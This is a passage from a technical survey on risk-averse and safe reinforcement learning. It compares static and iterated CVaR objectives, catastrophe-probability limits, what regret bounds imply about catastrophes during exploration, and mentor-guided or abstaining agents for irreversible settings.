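The hedging study by Zhang and Godin is a rare direct comparison of agents trained on the two objectives. Each agent sells a one-year option on four US bank shares for about $12 and trades the shares to limit its losses. Zhang and Godin trained one static agent at each risk level, and six iterated agents that differed in the scoring function used to estimate CVaR. They tested every agent on 10,000 simulated price paths.

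The table shows the results in dollars for agents trained at α = 0.05. The last four rows give the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, first for the full year and then for options with less time to run.

| | Static agent | Iterated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.22 | −1.13 to −1.09 |
| Standard deviation of profit | 2.64 | 1.71 to 1.94 |
| Worst 5%, full year | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
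| Worst 5%, 8 months | 4.22 | 3.93 to 4.37 |
| Worst 5%, 6 months | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| Worst 5%, 2 months | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

Over the full year, the static agent had smaller tail losses and a higher average profit than the iterated agents, but its results varied more. It was also ahead of all six iterated agents at ten months. At eight months the result depended on the scoring function, and at six months or less all six iterated agents did better.

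Zhang and Godin attribute the difference to how many shares the agents held. The static agent generally held more, so it earned more of the average gain on shares, which helped offset losses at the end. The iterated agents gave up this gain to avoid large losses along the way. The simulated shares had a positive expected return, which Zhang and Godin estimated from ten years of market data, so the static agent's advantage would probably be smaller in a market without such gains.

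Agents trained at the stricter risk level lost more, on average, in their worst 1% of cases. The static agent lost $9.42 when trained at α = 0.01 and $5.26 when trained at α = 0.05. The iterated agents lost $8.77 to $11.05 at α = 0.01 and $6.37 to $7.07 at α = 0.05. Four of the six iterated agents trained at α = 0.01 beat the static agent trained at that level on the static agent's own objective. Zhang and Godin suspect that training became unstable because so few simulated paths fell in the worst 1%. A designer worried about very rare losses may therefore do better to train at a milder level and measure the extreme tail separately.

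The experiment also shows that the iterated value can be far from any realistic loss. At α = 0.05, the iterated agents estimated the iterated CVaR of their costs at $108 to $138, before counting the price received for the option. The static CVaR of the static agent's costs was about $16. Zhang and Godin checked two of the iterated estimates with another method and got higher figures, $150 and $154.

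The study has some limits as evidence about catastrophes. Hedging losses vary continuously, and there is no disaster state that an agent can enter or avoid. Zhang and Godin also used one random seed for all runs and trained the two kinds of agent with different methods, so some of the gap may come from training rather than the objectives.

### Limiting the probability of catastrophe directly

If a designer can say exactly which events count as catastrophes, there is a more direct approach. The agent maximises its average return subject to the condition

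probability of catastrophe ≤ d,

where d is the highest acceptable probability. This suits tasks with a clear-cut event, such as a death or a crash, and an agreed tolerance, such as one in 10,000 episodes. CVaR at level α cannot express such a tolerance directly, because the agent will always trade some risk against ordinary rewards. For example, an agent choosing between a sure return of 0.5 and a return of 1 with a 1% chance of catastrophe takes the risk at α = 0.05, where the risky option is worth 0.8. It would take the sure return only if α were below 0.02, and a different set of rewards would require a different α.

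The probability of catastrophe is easy to plan with because it is an expected value. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses it to assess treatments. The agent receives −1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient recovers, with no other rewards and no discounting. The optimal value of a treatment is then minus the lowest achievable probability of death after it. A second value function, with a reward for recovery, gives the highest achievable probability of recovery in the same way. Both follow from the standard Bellman equation, so the agent needs neither a budget nor a risk level.

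Combining a limit with a separate reward is slightly more complicated because the best policy may have to choose at random. With d = 0.1% in the example above, the agent would take the risky option in one episode out of ten and the sure return in the rest, for an average return of 0.549. Some designers may find this hard to defend, since the agent meets the limit only on average and each risky episode carries ten times the permitted risk.

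Like static CVaR, a limit on the total probability of catastrophe can allow reckless behavior in rare states. If the agent reaches a state only once in 10,000 episodes, that state can add at most 0.01% to the total, so even certain catastrophe there would not by itself break a limit of 0.1%. Someone responsible for each situation as it arises, such as a doctor treating a patient with a rare condition, would need a limit in every state. Such limits can be impossible to meet when a state has no safe action.

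CVaR is a better choice than a limit on the probability of catastrophe when losses vary in size and no natural threshold separates bad from catastrophic. A limit on the probability of losing more than 90% treats losses of 91% and 100% as equally bad and ignores a loss of 89%. CVaR counts each loss in the worst fraction of outcomes according to its size.

If the probabilities are uncertain, a designer can combine a direct limit with the iterated adversary. The agent keeps its ordinary rewards separate and applies iterated CVaR only to a signal that is 0 after a catastrophe and 1 otherwise. One minus the resulting CVaR is the highest chance of catastrophe in any environment where no transition is more than 1/α times as likely as in the model. The designer chooses α based on how wrong the model might be. With α = 0.5, which allows any transition probability to double, the worst-case chance of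 catastrophe is 1% for the two-draw policy, 18% for ten steps of 1% and 34% for ten steps of 2%. This ranks the three policies correctly and leaves a margin for error in the model.

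## What does a low-regret guarantee say about harm during learning?

A learning agent causes harm through policies it tries and later drops. A regret bound limits only the total shortfall over all episodes, although Wang and colleagues write that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration". Under static CVaR, the bound also limits the expected number of extra catastrophes, and this limit is tight if every policy the agent tries is reasonably safe. The bound doesn't rule out a catastrophe in any particular episode. Under iterated CVaR, low regret need not limit even the total number of catastrophes.

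### A limit on the total shortfall

Wang and colleagues contrast low-regret algorithms with algorithms that only have to find a policy with a high CVaR. An algorithm of the second kind may spend half of its K episodes on reckless policies, as long as it returns a good one at the end. Its regret would then grow in proportion to K, so a regret bound of order √K rules out this behaviour.

However, the agent may incur the permitted shortfall at any time, spread over many episodes or concentrated in a few. If returns lie between 0 and 1, even a policy that is certain to end in catastrophe adds at most 1 to the regret per episode. A regret of 44,700 over a million episodes is therefore compatible with catastrophe in 44,700 of them.

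Regret also leaves out the harm done by the best policy. Suppose the return is 0 after a catastrophe and 1 otherwise, and the safest available policy ends in catastrophe in 1% of episodes. An agent that follows this policy from the start has zero regret and causes about 10,000 catastrophes in a million episodes.

### From regret to catastrophes

With these two returns, static regret converts directly into catastrophes. Let pₖ be the probability of catastrophe under the policy in episode k, and p* the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. As long as these probabilities do not exceed α, the static CVaR of a policy is 1 − p/α, so episode k adds (pₖ − p*)/α to the regret. Summing over the episodes gives

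Σₖ (pₖ − p*) = α × static regret.

The left-hand side is the expected number of excess catastrophes, meaning those beyond what the safest policy would have caused.

The main term of the best regret bound is √(SAK/α) for S states, A actions and K episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this term allows √(αSAK) excess catastrophes. With 20 states, 5 actions, a million episodes and α = 0.05, the term is about 44,700, which allows about 2,200 excess catastrophes.

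For episodes of 10 steps, the slower-growing terms of the same bound allow another 51,600 excess catastrophes. But if no policy has a catastrophe probability above 5%, the agent cannot cause more than 50,000 in a million episodes anyway. The bound therefore provides no information about harm over the first million episodes, and the 2,200 only indicates how harm grows in the very long run.

Some excess catastrophes are unavoidable. In the bandit problems behind Wang and colleagues' lower bound, every action fails with a probability at or just below α, so the conversion from regret to excess catastrophes is exact. With 100 actions and the same α and K, their bound, including its constant, gives a regret of at least about 680 on some problem, or 34 excess catastrophes.

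The conversion weakens once the agent tries policies with a catastrophe probability above α. Their static CVaR is 0, so each adds 1 − p*/α to the regret, whether it ends in catastrophe 6% of the time or always. Allowing for the worst case gives

expected excess catastrophes ≤ [ α(1 − p*) / (α − p*) ] × static regret,

for p* below α. At α = 0.05, the factor in brackets is 1 if a completely safe policy exists and 4.8 if the safest policy has a 4% risk, compared with 0.05 when all policies stay below α. A regret of 44,700 then allows 44,700 or about 215,000 excess catastrophes instead of 2,200. If even the safest policy has a risk of α or more, every policy has zero regret, and regret places no limit on catastrophes at all.

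### How optimism adds to the harm

Optimistic algorithms try such policies because an action with little data looks better than it is. CVaR-UCBVI initially treats an untried action as if it could not lead to any shortfall. Wang and colleagues call their low estimate of the shortfall "pessimistic", but it makes unknown actions look safe.

Their bandit algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, shows how much harm this can do. It scores each action by its estimated CVaR plus a bonus of

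(1/α) × [ √(2αL/N) + L/N ],

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and L is ln(AK/δ), with δ the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose one action always returns 1 and another always ends in catastrophe and returns 0. The deadly action's score consists entirely of its bonus. The agent keeps returning to it until this bonus falls to about 1, the value of the safe action. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a million episodes, that takes about 1,370 tries, each of them a catastrophe.

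At α = 1, where the agent maximises the average return, the same formula gives about 70 tries. The more risk-averse agent therefore tries the deadly action about 20 times as often, because dividing by α magnifies the estimation error that the bonus has to cover.

Most of this harm comes from a loose bonus. If the action's true failure probability were at most 5%, the probability of seven failures in a row would be less than one in a billion. An algorithm with tighter confidence limits could therefore reject the action after a few tries. It would still have to try the action at least once, unless it had another source of information.

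### Why iterated regret has no general conversion

Iterated regret cannot be converted in the same way because iterated CVaR does not always rank policies by their probability of catastrophe. Compare two policies from the previous section, one where catastrophe takes two 5% draws in a row and one with ten steps of 1% risk each. The first has a 0.25% probability of catastrophe and the second 9.6%, but iterated CVaR at α = 0.05 ranks the second higher, with a value of 0.107 against 0.

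An agent that always follows the second policy has zero iterated regret, but over a million episodes it causes about 93,000 more catastrophes than the first policy. An agent that always follows the first policy has an iterated regret of 107,000 and causes no excess catastrophes. Iterated regret therefore can't be converted into excess catastrophes by a general factor, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

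A special case does allow one. If a completely safe policy exists, its iterated value is 1, and the previous section's inequality limits the risk of every other policy. A policy that falls short by g has a catastrophe probability of at most

1 − (1 − g)^α.

For small g, this limit is close to αg, as under static CVaR. At α = 0.05, a shortfall of 0.1 allows a catastrophe probability of about 0.5%. The limit never exceeds g, so the expected number of catastrophes is at most the iterated regret.

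Even then, the known regret bounds are too large to be useful at this scale. With the numbers above, episodes of 10 steps and a smallest visitation probability of 0.001, the main term of Du and colleagues' bound is about 89 million, but a million episodes can contain at most a million catastrophes.

### Learning of a catastrophe by causing it

MaxWP, the worst-path algorithm, takes the minimum only over next states the agent has already observed. A catastrophic state therefore affects an action's estimate only after the agent has landed in it, so an agent that learns by trial alone must experience at least one catastrophe to learn of a catastrophic transition.

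For MaxWP, one catastrophe is also enough to make the agent avoid an action from then on if it has a better one, because the minimum falls at once and never rises again. However, the algorithm keeps a separate record for each state and action, so an agent that has driven off a cliff at one point learns nothing about the cliff's edge elsewhere. If 20 states each have one deadly action, the agent must go through at least 20 catastrophes to learn about all of them by trial.

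An agent cannot count on finding a safe action first. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) proves a lower bound for problems in which an agent discovers invalid actions only by playing them. In the first state, one action is valid, and each of the others moves the agent to a state with no further reward. With N actions and T episodes, every algorithm loses, on average, at least the full reward of min{T, N}/4 episodes in the worst case. With 100 actions and at least 100 episodes, the loss is at least the full reward of 25 episodes.

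The agent needs information from elsewhere to avoid even the first catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two earlier algorithms that satisfy safety constraints the agent does not know at the start. Both require a known policy that meets the constraints by some margin, observations of the safety costs, and periodic resets.

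### What the reset assumes

In the episodic model, every episode starts in the same state, whatever happened in the previous one. The agent therefore loses at most one episode's return to a catastrophe, and it can apply what it has learned in the next episode. This is true in a simulator. In a hospital, the next episode is another patient, so the agent can learn from a death, but starting a new episode does not undo it. A crashed helicopter has to be replaced before the next episode, and if there is no replacement, learning ends.

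Optimism depends on this second chance. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism effectively assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes. Algorithms for a single unbroken run usually assume instead that the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can always recover.

If neither assumption holds, a single mistake can permanently lower the agent's reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Over T steps, a wrong first choice leads to regret of T − 1, so no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T.

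### Learning when errors are permanent

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even a much weaker goal than low regret can be fatal. The goal is for the agent to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is, so an agent stuck in a trap meets this goal once it makes the best of the trap. The main assumption is that no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever.

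Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that one more attempt would lead to those rewards. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or becomes unable to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act for this to happen.

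As an alternative, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks goes to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's initial set of hypotheses includes the true environment and the mentor's policy. It covers only the safety of exploration, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly when it acts on its own. In a small grid world with permanent traps, Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps and outperformed the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves.

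Plaut, Zhu and Russell set a stricter target than low average regret. The gap between their agent's total probability of catastrophe and the mentor's must go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. They first prove that this is impossible in general if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also goes to zero. In the worst case, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

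The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and advice about one situation must remain nearly valid in similar ones. The agent then follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. If a single number describes each situation, the gap shrinks as T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows as T^(5/6), ignoring logarithmic and other factors. Over a million rounds, these rates give a gap of about 1% and about 100,000 questions.

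Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to MDPs without resets. They compare the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned on its own path, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps adding regret at every later step. Under similar assumptions, regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 with one dimension and about 534,000 with ten, so with ten dimensions the agent would ask for help more than half the time. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two states are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

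Liaw and Plaut do without a mentor by letting the agent abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The agent starts with a policy that works in one familiar situation, and the policy's reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar. Any algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Their cautious algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows harm. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than T. But no algorithm can guarantee such slow growth if every situation is far from the familiar one, because the agent cannot safely find out whether acting would help.
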